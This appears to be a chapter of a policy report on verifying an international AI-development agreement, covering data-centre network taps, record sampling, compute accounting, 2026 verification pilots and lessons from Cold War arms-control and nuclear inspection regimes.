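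Rerunning a large model requires fast AI chips, which both sides may distrust. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer give such a chip the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed result, then compare the two results itself. A compromised chip could not copy the claimed result because it would never have received it.

A machine could still convey a little information by failing to agree when it should. The two sides would therefore set a limit on faults and investigate if either side's equipment exceeded it.

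### Guards, cables and walls

This design avoids shared chips by relying heavily on physical security. If a data centre had a second cable that bypassed the taps, the fingerprints would be accurate but incomplete. Cankaya assumes the two sides continuously watch the perimeter, the cabling of the taps, and everyone who enters, including which machines they touch. Sensors check for unusual radio or sound signals and send the inspecting side only an alarm. Inspectors also examine randomly selected optical parts, seals and sensors. Much of this could build on the gate controls already described.

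The isolated room needs stricter protection than the rest of the building. It contains the inspecting side's programmable computers next to the operator's models and customer data, so even a very slow leak could matter. But the room may need only three racks, which are much easier to guard than a campus. Cankaya suggests teams of guards from varied backgrounds who watch one another. It is still unclear how to install the equipment, and how to power it without creating a new route for leaks.

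### What the taps would cost

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, finds that the boundary of a data centre carries surprisingly little traffic. The estimate starts with a unit of 256 Nvidia chips that answers customers at the speed DeepSeek has reported for its own models, which comes to about 385,000 tokens a second. With its packaging, each token takes up about 250 bytes:

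385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes a second, or 0.77 gigabits a second.

A site with 200,000 chips has almost 800 such units, so about 600 gigabits a second would cross its boundary. In case real traffic is much heavier, Cankaya priced equipment that could handle 100 times that traffic. The equipment came to $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis sites.

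The links from one 256-chip unit to the others can carry about 205,000 gigabits a second, roughly 340 times the estimated boundary traffic of the whole 200,000-chip site. That is too much to store, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and having a switch connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recording device. Capturing 0.01 percent of the traffic would cost about $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million.

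| Place of the taps | What passes | What the taps would capture | Estimated share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | Requests, answers, commands, files | Everything | About 0.01% |
| Between chips and storage | Training data, saved models | Fingerprints of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between chips | Intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic, partly because regulators require accurate records. But exchange taps do not have to resist a hostile government, and they work on slower links than those between AI chips. Some of the newest racks also connect their chips with copper cables, which a fibre splitter cannot copy. Tapping those cables would require help from the manufacturers and at least a year of preparation.

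A broken tap could cost an operator more in lost income than the price of the tap. Cankaya calculates that a unit producing 50 billion tokens a day, at $2 per million, earns $100,000 a day. If an active tap on the unit's only outside link failed, that income would stop until someone repaired the tap, so operators would want spares in place.

The cheapest taps, those at the boundary, suit inference better than training. Every answer to a customer crosses the boundary, but a training run can last weeks with most of its traffic staying inside. Boundary taps would record the commands that started the run, any data that came in and the finished model if it left. Cankaya says that to follow the training itself, inspectors would need to either treat the whole training cluster as one guarded unit or tap the links between chips. The example agreement is about training, so its inspectors would probably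 need some of the more expensive taps as well.

### How many records to check

Inspectors could not recompute everything, but a modest random sample can be very informative. If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 0.1 percent of records are false and inspectors check 5,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99 percent. The total number of records hardly affects this chance, as with mislabelled chips at a factory.

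| Share of records that are false | 1,000 checks | 5,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 99% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 39% | 95% |

A forbidden training run would take up a noticeable share of the records even at the largest site. In 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would be about 2 percent of that, and a run of 10^25 about 0.2 percent. Suppose inspectors spread 5,000 checks over the 90 days, about 56 a day, and the operator falsely described the run as customer service. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of catching the larger run within three days and the smaller one within 25. If the operator rushed and used the whole site for two days, nearly every record from those days would be false, and the first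 check would probably expose the run. Sampling could therefore give earlier warning than a yearly visit.

These figures depend on three assumptions. The operator must not be able to predict which records the inspectors will choose. Each record must represent about the same amount of computation, or the inspectors must give larger jobs a proportionally larger chance of selection. The check must also detect every false record among those selected. If it detected only half of them, the chance of success in the 5,000-check example would fall only from 99 to 92 percent.

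The most important assumption is that all the work leaves a record. Sampling can show that the records are true, but no number of checks would find a job that left no record.

Cryptography might one day make the isolated room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, to prove a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 5,000 proofs would take one chip about 46 days, or 46 chips about a day. But the leading models are much larger, and these proofs do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

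### Power meters, built-in functions and people

Inspectors could look for missing records by working out how much computing the chips must have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which drew on 18 interviews with experts, calls this compute accounting. Power meters show how many hours the chips were active, and the inspectors compare that with the hours the declared work should have taken:

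hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip per hour × share of peak speed achieved).

Suppose meters show that 10,000 chips as fast as an H100 were active for a 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares work totalling 9 × 10^24 operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, that work would take 6.25 million chip-hours, leaving 13 percent unexplained. But if the operator's engineers had reached 50 percent, the same work would have taken only 5 million, leaving 31 percent unexplained. An honest operator with inefficient software could also have a large gap. Actual speeds range from below 1 percent of peak to around 90 percent, so the inspectors would need a good estimate of how fast each type of job should run. They could narrow the range by comparing power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce.

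Sampling and accounting work well together because sampling tests whether the declared work is real and accounting tests whether anything is missing. A 10 percent accounting error would still be serious at a very large site. Ten percent of Colossus 2 is about 147,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 20 days.

Chips could also keep their own records. Some already have security functions that control which software can start, or that encrypt data while the chip works on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests extending these so that a chip signs a certificate for each job, stating which model and data it used. This would give the most direct view of the computation, but both sides would have to trust the chip. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in such functions in 2024 across its own and AMD's products. China would also have little reason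 to trust certificates from an American chip in an American data centre. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, far more than even the most expensive taps.

Inspectors could start using people as sources of information sooner than they could use chips, though people are harder to standardise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, and any of them might notice that a declaration was wrong. All relevant employees could visit an inspectors' office regularly, so that a visit would not single anyone out. These methods need no new equipment and could also expose an attempt to tamper with the taps, but nobody knows how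 reliable they are. A government might be able to limit knowledge of a violation to a small, loyal group, which would become easier as AI did more of the engineering.

The paper concludes that these methods could eventually provide six largely independent layers of checking: chip functions, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. It also concludes that states will probably be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

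### The 2026 pilots

Two companies have begun to test parts of such systems on real hardware. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s, which are H100s with more and faster memory. The pilot combines network taps with a recomputation method called DiFR, which tests statistically whether the declared model could have produced a given answer. DiFR allows for small rounding differences, so it does not require the exact repetition that Cankaya wants. Amodo is also working on fingerprinting network traffic, analysing power use and confirming that a computer's memory is empty.

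The startup Lucid Computing is building a test site where others try to defeat the checks. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the first set-up adds equipment to two servers with eight H100s each and tests three claims, including one about where the computation takes place. The institute that hosts the site provides an independent team of attackers and decides what they will try, without showing Lucid the plan in advance. The agreement requires the results to be published even if the checks fail. Amodo reports that government money pays for the team.

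Neither company's announcement includes any results. Lucid's arrangement is the more demanding test, because engineers who attack their own system may overlook the weaknesses they built into it. Both pilots are small, and Lucid's 16 chips have about one ninety-thousandth of Colossus 2's capacity. A pilot of that size can show whether taps and recomputation work and whether a skilled attacker can defeat them, but not what the boundary traffic of a huge site looks like or how well guards can control a campus with thousands of workers.

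Cankaya's gateway device is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a 200,000-chip site would need about 15,000 times as much. Other researchers have built related devices for links of 100 gigabits a second, so speed may not be the main difficulty. The paper's estimate for a small demonstration is roughly the cost of a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

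### False alarms and work across several sites

If inspectors check 5,000 records and innocent faults spoil 0.1 percent of the checks, they will get five false alarms on average. An operator who had falsified 0.1 percent of the records would cause about five more. To tell ten alarms from five, inspectors would need to know the normal error rate very well, and the number would still vary by chance. Repeating a check would remove errors from the isolated room, but not a fault in the original work. Such faults are common on large sites. The *Fingerprinting* paper uses figures that Meta published about one of its training runs to estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

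Someone would then have to decide who or what had caused each failure. Cankaya warns that an operator could dismiss real violations as malfunctions, but that the inspecting side would soon destroy the agreement if it treated every malfunction as a violation. The draft calls for thorough testing to find the usual causes of false alarms, and for an agreed series of steps, each with more disclosure than the last, that ends in a finding of either technical error or bad faith. It does not specify the steps. They would be hard to negotiate, because the operator would have to reveal more just when relations were worst. At Votkinsk, the two governments had to send experts to the site to settle a dispute over one X-ray machine.

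The plan also assumes that an operator can explain nearly all outgoing traffic as the result of incoming traffic. Ordinary data centres produce a lot of other traffic, such as maintenance reports, and Cankaya asks specialists how much of it operators could make reproducible. No one knows whether the boundary traffic of a real AI site stays within the 100-fold margin in the cost estimate.

Training across several sites would make that estimate even less reliable. Developers can divide one run among data centres, which then exchange intermediate results over long-distance cables. The boundary taps would have to handle that traffic as well as the answers sent to customers. To recompute a piece of the run at one site, inspectors would also need matching data from the others, possibly from different companies. A common label for each run would let the joint secretariat add up its parts. The total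 would still omit work done at a site in a country outside the agreement, or at an undeclared data centre, which would have no taps.

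## Short-notice visits and searches for undeclared sites

Even at a declared data centre with taps and a guarded gate, someone must periodically check that the cameras, seals and registers still match what is in the building. The missile treaties allowed short-notice visits to declared sites, and both sides used them heavily. The treaties gave inspectors much weaker rights to search anywhere else, and the international bodies that later gained stronger rights have struggled to use them.

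### A visit under the INF Treaty

The inspection protocol of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) set a time limit for nearly every step. To inspect an SS-20 base, for example, the United States had to send notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at least 16 hours before its team landed in Moscow. The notice included the inspectors' names, their arrival time and when they would name the base, but it did not identify the base.

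Soviet escorts met the plane and examined the team's equipment. Between 4 and 24 hours after landing, the team leader gave the name and coordinates of the base to be inspected. The Soviet side then had one hour to stop any missile, launcher or related equipment from leaving the base, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. FAS's *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history, explains that the Soviets had to be able to reach any of 72 sites from Moscow within nine hours, so both countries set aside aircraft to carry inspectors.

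For at least 20 hours, the host therefore knew that inspectors were coming but not where they would go. According to a defence file, *Pages 11-13 from DEFE 70-2838* (2023), British officials expecting a team from the former Soviet Union at RAF Alconbury, for example, knew only that it might inspect Greenham Common, Molesworth or both.

At the base, escorts handed over a site diagram and a count of the missiles and launchers present. After a briefing of up to an hour, the inspectors had 24 hours to inspect the site. A team had at most ten members, at least two of whom had to speak the host's language. Inspectors could split into pairs, watch the exits and search any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. They could also look inside any building or container big enough to hold an item the treaty covered, but could examine a declared missile only from the outside.

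The inspectors' tools were mostly tape measures, scales and flashlights. If the escorts could not explain something that puzzled the inspectors, an escort photographed it with the inspectors' Polaroid camera and gave each side a print. The two team leaders could agree to extend a visit by up to eight hours, but FAS's *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment* reports that nobody did so in the first three years.

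The Soviet Union converted some SS-20 bases to the permitted SS-25, so inspectors there, like those at Votkinsk, had to tell the two missiles apart inside closed canisters. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister and compared them with readings taken from both missiles in 1989. If the result differed from the expected one by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random for opening, according to the official history published by the On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran the American inspections.

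Within two hours of finishing the inspection, the team leader gave the escorts a written report in English and Russian, listing what the team had counted and measured. The host could add comments. The team leader and an escort signed the report, and each side kept a copy. Both sides had to finish the paperwork within four hours. The inspectors recorded what they could not explain, but did not rule on whether anyone had broken the treaty. Their governments could raise the unexplained findings in the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that met in Geneva.

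Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. By June 1994 each had made all 105 visits allowed up to then, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). The last missiles had been eliminated in May 1991, so for three years both governments had used their full quotas to inspect sites that were supposed to have none.

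### New START's smaller quota

New START allowed 18 short-notice visits a year, down from 28 under START I. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides them into ten Type One visits, to bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight Type Two visits, to places that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, inspectors on a Type One visit to a missile base under New START chose one missile and counted its warheads. START I had used separate visits to check a base's inventory and to count warheads, so the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* treats one Type One visit as equal to two START I visits. By October of the treaty's second year, American teams had made 14 visits and Russian teams 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty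 Year Two*.

Edward Warner, who represented the defence secretary in the negotiations, told senators that the visits would deter cheating because each side could uncover differences "between what is reported and what is actually happening" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*). How much the visits deter must depend partly on how likely they are to uncover such differences.

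### How many sites to visit

Suppose a country has 50 declared data centres and two of them are breaking the rules. Inspectors choose *n* different sites at random, and they will recognise a violation if they visit the right place. Their chance of finding at least one is

1 − [(50 − *n*) × (49 − *n*)] ÷ (50 × 49).

Ten visits give a 36 percent chance and twenty give 64 percent. To reach 90 percent, the inspectors would need to visit 34 of the 50 sites.

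New START could manage with fewer visits than START I because it covered fewer sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 35 Russian sites under New START, compared with 70 sites in four former Soviet republics under START I.

| Case, with two sites in violation | Sites | Visits | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 50 | 10 | 36% |
| Example above | 50 | 20 | 64% |
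| START I | 70 | 28 | 64% |
| New START | 35 | 18 | 77% |
| Data centres in Epoch AI's database | 99 | 10 | 19% |
| Data centres in Epoch AI's database | 99 | 20 | 36% |

The treaty rows are simplified, because real inspectors sometimes returned to the same base and each type of visit suited only some sites. Inspectors also use satellite images and tips to choose where to go, and one visit to a suspicious site can be worth more than ten random visits.

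The calculation has a more serious weakness for AI. It depends on the violation being visible on whatever day inspectors come, which is reasonable for a missile in a shed. But a site with 100,000 chips as fast as an H100 would need only 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations. If two of the 50 sites each carried out one such run during the year, and ten visits fell on random days, the chance of catching either run in progress would be only about 3 percent. Visits can improve on that only if the site keeps evidence of what it did on days when no inspectors were there.

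### A day in a data centre

A team of ten with the same 24 hours could do a fair amount in a data centre:

- Read the serial numbers in a random sample of racks and compare them with the register. If each pair of inspectors took five minutes per rack, the team could check 300 racks in five hours, which would give it a 95 percent chance of finding a problem that affected 1 percent of them.
- Examine the seals, cameras and network taps, and look for cables that bypass the taps.
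- Compare the rooms, cables and cooling equipment with the declared design.
- Read the power meters and compare the totals with the declared work.
- Choose past records for recomputation.
- Interview technicians, including those on the night shift.

Recomputation might not finish within the day, but the inspectors could select and seal the records before they left. The other checks would show what equipment was present and whether anyone had interfered with the monitoring, but they would not directly show what the chips had been doing the week before.

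The INF timetable would also give an operator far too much time to prepare. At least 20 hours would pass before the inspectors named the site, and up to 30 before they started work. At 40 percent of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could get through almost two-thirds of a run of 10^26 operations in those 30 hours. An operator could also use the time to remove evidence, although some kinds are much easier to remove than others. The times below are rough estimates:

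| Evidence | Time needed to change or remove it | What inspectors might still find |
|---|---|---|
| Program running on the chips | Seconds to minutes | Earlier fingerprints from the taps, power records |
| A saved model of one terabyte | About 80 seconds to copy out at 100 gigabits a second | A record of the transfer, if it passed a tap |
| Encrypted logs and training data | Seconds, by deleting the key | Fingerprints with no data to match them |
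| Cables between the chips | Hours to days | Broken seals, a layout that differs from the plan |
| Thousands of chips | Days to weeks | Empty racks, gate records, camera footage |
| Power and cooling equipment | Months | More capacity than the declared chips need |

A missile base had nothing comparable to the first three rows. The one-hour limit for freezing an SS-20 base was short enough because a 17-metre missile on a heavy launcher is hard to remove unseen. A freeze on a data centre would have to cover records as well as equipment, and begin at every site as soon as the first notice arrived. Even then, an operator who intended to cheat could ignore the freeze. Inspectors would have a remedy only if they already held fingerprints of the records, because missing data would then count as a failed check.

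Shorter notice would help with the slower changes. Inspectors who kept an office near a large campus could arrive within an hour or two. An agreement called the Additional Protocol already lets IAEA inspectors who are on a nuclear site for a routine inspection ask for access to another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. But an operator could still delete a key before any inspector arrived, so short-notice visits to data centres would be most useful for checking that the taps, meters and cameras had been recording accurately.

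### Places that nobody declared

All the visits described so far were to listed sites. The INF Treaty let inspectors return to bases that had been removed from its list, and START I allowed three such visits a year, according to an official analysis published by FAS. Neither provision covered sites that had never been listed.

START I went slightly further. Its suspect-site inspections let each side check that the other was not secretly assembling mobile long-range missiles, but only at plants both had named in advance. Either side could request a special visit to any other site, but the other could decline and try to address the concern another way. The United States had already retreated from "anytime, anywhere" inspection and did not want a stronger right.

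The Chemical Weapons Convention goes much further on paper. Any member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of five security agreements, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note that inspectors can come with 12 hours' notice and that the accused state cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it.

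The accused state can still delay an inspection by negotiating over the site's boundary and over managed access. It has up to 108 hours after the team lands to let the inspectors in, and they watch the exits in the meantime. That delay is tolerable for chemicals, which can leave traces in soil and pipes for years. But in 108 hours, Colossus 2 could complete two training runs of 10^26 operations and start a third.

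No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members have had reasons to request one. Wasil and colleagues describe Syria's use of chemical weapons and its failure to comply with inspectors. Governments dealt with Syria through fact-finding missions and other procedures instead. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power as its patron. An accuser may also have to reveal its intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The first request will seem more hostile the longer states go without making one.

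### Iraq and North Korea

The nuclear inspectors' experience suggests that hidden work is easier to find than to get in to see. Before 1991, IAEA teams regularly visited declared reactors at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on the secret weapons programme in other buildings there. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings. Inspectors would face the same problem at an AI campus where the owner had declared only ten of twelve buildings.

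In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could demand "special inspections" at undeclared places. The Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to declare much more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may also take swabs that can reveal tiny particles of uranium or plutonium.

North Korea tested the special inspection almost at once. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990. The inspectors' samples indicated at least three operations, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite images showed two places near the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like disguised waste stores. Waste from them could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

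In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect both places. North Korea answered that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council in April. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactor but put off the question of past plutonium. Inspectors never examined the two sites, and in 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

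The monitoring worked very well in this case. Swabs and satellite images exposed a false declaration within a year, and the agency knew exactly where to look next, but it could not force North Korea to let inspectors in. An AI inspectorate would be equally unable to force either of the two leading AI powers to admit its inspectors, and both can also veto any action by the Security Council.

### What a refusal is worth

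Critics of the INF Treaty had predicted that inspections might not settle suspicions of cheating. In January 1988 Halsted, a former official of the American arms control agency, wrote in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that satellites and other intelligence would supply the reasons for inspecting any suspicious site. Halsted asked whether Moscow would then let the inspectors in. If it did and they found nothing, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence. Halsted argued that inspections would inspire the most confidence when Americans already believed the Soviets were complying, and might worsen suspicion in a real dispute.

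Supporters of inspection can reply that a guilty state has no good option. If it refuses, it publicly breaks a treaty obligation, and the accuser no longer has to prove the original charge. If it stalls while it clears the site, it must move things quickly when satellite surveillance is closest. *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, which Baker, Hart and Doherty wrote for the Pentagon during the INF talks, is compatible with this view. It recommended using inspectors alongside satellites, never as a replacement, because inspectors depend on the host's cooperation.

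Iraq showed both the strength of this reply and how it can mislead. In June 1991 Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a military site near Fallujah and fired over their heads, but the inspectors still photographed a convoy of trucks leaving with equipment for enriching uranium. The attempt to hide the equipment produced better evidence than an unobstructed tour of the site might have. Over the following decade, Iraq's continued obstruction helped convince Western governments that it was still hiding forbidden weapons, but American investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

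A refusal is also informative only where there is a clear duty to admit inspectors. By 2018 the United States was accusing Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with the 9M729 missile. The Moscow Times (2018) reported Russia's reply that the missile's range put it outside the treaty and that Washington was looking for an excuse to leave. The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001, so the United States could not demand a visit, and it withdrew in 2019.

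For AI, refusals would probably be more common and harder to interpret. A government might turn inspectors away to protect intelligence work or a company's trade secrets, and a government hiding a forbidden training run would give the same reasons. A few days' delay could also be all a violator needed. Negotiators could reduce these problems by agreeing in advance on the consequences of a refusal. For example, a side that kept inspectors out for more than 24 hours might have to shut off power to the building. The shutdown would cost the host some money but would not expose its secrets, and satellites could roughly check it by watching the cooling equipment.

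### Finding a hidden data centre

Someone has to find an undeclared site before anyone can ask to visit it. The earlier example of a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, would need about 8 MW and could perform 10^25 operations in 29 days. Its owner could keep it in one building or divide it among ten.

Satellite images are best at finding large sites. A campus of 100 MW or more needs rows of cooling units, a substation and usually a year or more of visible construction. An 8 MW cluster could fit in an old factory or warehouse that already had a suitable power supply, and its cooling equipment could be mistaken for a cold store's. Infrared images might show waste heat, but many factories release as much. If the cluster were divided among ten buildings, each would draw 0.8 MW, and an analyst who did not already suspect the buildings would have little reason to examine them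 closely.

Electricity records would be more revealing, if inspectors could get them from utilities in the inspected country, some of which are state-owned. The cluster would use about 70 gigawatt-hours a year, as much as roughly 6,500 American homes, and unlike most businesses it would draw nearly the same power at three in the morning as at noon. But an aluminium smelter also draws steady power, and a large one uses several hundred megawatts, so the cluster's 8 MW would barely show in a smelter's records. The owner could also generate power on site.

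Customs and sales data remain useful when chips are divided among many buildings, because the total number bought stays the same. At 72 chips to a rack, 10,000 chips fill about 140 racks, and they need fast network equipment that few other customers want. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use. One of the most practical was a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day and labels them by country and facility, and analysts then check the entries by hand. Krawec suggests that researchers could build one for AI, including shipping information on computing hardware, without any government's permission.

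Such a database would be incomplete. Smugglers falsify their papers, and chips that a country makes for itself never pass through customs. Krawec rates formal hardware inventories as much less feasible, because no organisation has the power to demand them.

Whistleblowers can expose a site of any size. Wasil and colleagues recall that an exile group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and that defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had broken a treaty that had no inspections. People have exposed some of the largest known violations, but often years after the work began. A hidden AI cluster would need builders, electricians, network engineers and researchers. An owner who divided it among ten buildings to hide it from satellites would need more of these workers, which would increase the risk of a leak.

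| Source | Site of 100 MW or more | One site of 8 MW | Ten sites of 0.8 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good | Poor without a tip | Very poor |
| Electricity records | Good, if the host shares them | Fair, but easy to disguise | Poor |
| Customs and sales data | Good for imported chips | Fair for imported chips | Fair for imported chips |
| Whistleblowers | Fair | Unpredictable | Unpredictable, with more people to leak |

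These ratings are rough judgments because nobody has published a test in which one team hid a data centre and another tried to find it. A friendly government could run such a test on its own territory fairly cheaply and without a treaty.

The sources are much more useful together. If a hidden site could be in any of 500 buildings, ten random visits would have a 2 percent chance of finding it. If customs records pointed to one region, and electricity data then narrowed the list to 20 buildings, ten visits would have a 50 percent chance. Such a search might well find a cluster of 10,000 chips within a few months, but it would be much less likely to find one within the 29 days that a run of 10^25 operations would take.

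### The Uppsala studies and automatic triggers

If states will not accuse one another, a treaty might allow inspections to be triggered by data instead. This proposal came from an event in April 2026 where about 60 students, researchers and arms control professionals spent two days working with the treaty databases of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The main dataset describes 99 verification mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015. Each mechanism is one way of checking one obligation, so a single treaty can have many.

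Andersson Sundén and colleagues sorted the mechanisms by who does the inspecting: the parties themselves, a body that the treaty creates, or an existing organisation. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used the same data to compare what inspectors may see and what starts an inspection. Their main results were:

| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms in two-party treaties where the parties inspect each other | 58 of 61 (95%) |
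| Mechanisms in treaties with more parties that use an institution's inspectors | 47% |
| Challenge inspections assigned to institutions | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Share of all mechanisms assigned to institutions | 21% |
| Treaty clauses against interfering with satellites and similar means | 10, all in two-party treaties |

Institutions were also eight to nine times as likely as the parties themselves to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that send data continuously. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional inspectors tended to get access to wider areas, while states that inspected each other looked more closely at particular items. In a related post, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) add that it matters whether inspections happen automatically or only on request.

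The figures describe what negotiators wrote into treaties. They do not show which arrangements caught violations, and some of the 13 challenge mechanisms have never been used. Treaties between Washington and Moscow contain many mechanisms each, so the 61 two-party mechanisms are not 61 independent cases, and the 95 percent may mostly reflect how two governments liked to work. The number of treaties is also uncertain, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 and Chennery and colleagues count 31. The data still make it fairly clear that states have rarely had a third party check a two-sided deal like the example agreement.

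Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a larger treaty, with many members and a new inspectorate. It would rely mainly on a monitoring network that uses electricity data, chip exports, patterns in cloud computing and information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when a member asked or the data looked wrong. An unexplained anomaly in computing would start a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not define an anomaly, which they list as future work.

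If software checked 99 sites once a week and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the results, it would trigger about 51 needless visits a year, nearly three times New START's entire annual quota. An error rate of 0.1 percent would lead to about five, which seems manageable. But a threshold for flagging sites that was high enough to avoid false alarms would also let a careful operator stay just below it. The inspectorate could send a written query first and a team only if the answer was poor, but this would delay the visit by several days.

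Staffing might be difficult too. By the Uppsala estimates, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules would also need constant revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Schwab's *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, another study from the event, goes further and describes AI as a field that cannot be adequately inspected by physical means.

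An automatic trigger would work best at declared sites, where meters and taps supply the data. A hidden site has neither, so only indirect signs such as electricity use or missing chips could activate the trigger, and those signs seldom point to one building. A trigger also cannot force a host to admit inspectors. In 1993 an international agency with laboratory evidence requested an inspection in North Korea, and North Korea still refused. However, a trigger could have started an inspection of Syria without a request from any government. That could be enough to get inspectors inside where a host might accept a routine request but not an accusation.

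## Protecting secrets while inspectors are present

A government can agree to foreign inspections and still worry about what the inspectors will learn. Consent and reciprocity can answer objections about sovereignty, or who has authority over a place, but they don't protect secrets, because an inspector sees just as much when the host has agreed to the visit. Host governments have feared that inspectors would learn weapon designs, companies' trade secrets or, in Khrushchev's case, the locations of targets.

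### Escorts, luggage and instruments

The rules for monitoring American and Soviet nuclear tests, signed in June 1990, gave the host close control over its visitors. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) lists the protections it considered essential. American officials could escort Soviet personnel at all times, restrict their travel and contacts, examine any equipment they brought, and search their baggage and mail.

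The committee still expected Soviet intelligence to exploit the visits. American agencies had not finished assessing the risks at the Nevada Test Site or at the places where the inspectors might live. The committee wanted the president to delay bringing the treaty into force until there was enough money and time to prepare.

Escorts can control where visitors walk but cannot see what their instruments record. To address this, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 required visitors to bring two identical sets of certain instruments. The host chose one set for use and could examine the other, so a visitor who hid a recorder in only one set risked the host finding it. The same method would suit network taps and other small devices in a data centre, though the host could still miss a flaw built into both sets.

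Secrets can also leave in inspectors' instruments. In *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on that treaty, Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that researchers there had found traces of a sample inside the machine that analysed it, even after thorough cleaning. A company could buy and keep the exposed parts for about $15,000 per inspection.

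An AI agreement could adopt the same rule, so that any computer that had handled the operator's data stayed on site until the operator destroyed it. At $30,000 a chip, the chips in three racks of 72 would cost about $6.5 million. That is expensive for an inspection but little compared with the price of a large data centre.

### Covers over warheads

Under START I, inspectors checked that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty assigned to its type. An expert could learn something about a warhead's performance from its shape, so the host could cover the warheads before the inspectors looked.

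Under New START, inspectors recorded the actual number of warheads on a chosen missile. The host could cover each object separately, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. If the host said an object was not a nuclear weapon, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

Covers led to disputes when they hid too much. In 2005 the State Department complained that some Russian covers, and how they were fitted, had made it hard for American inspectors to confirm the count under START I. The two governments' agreement to allow covers had not settled how large they could be.

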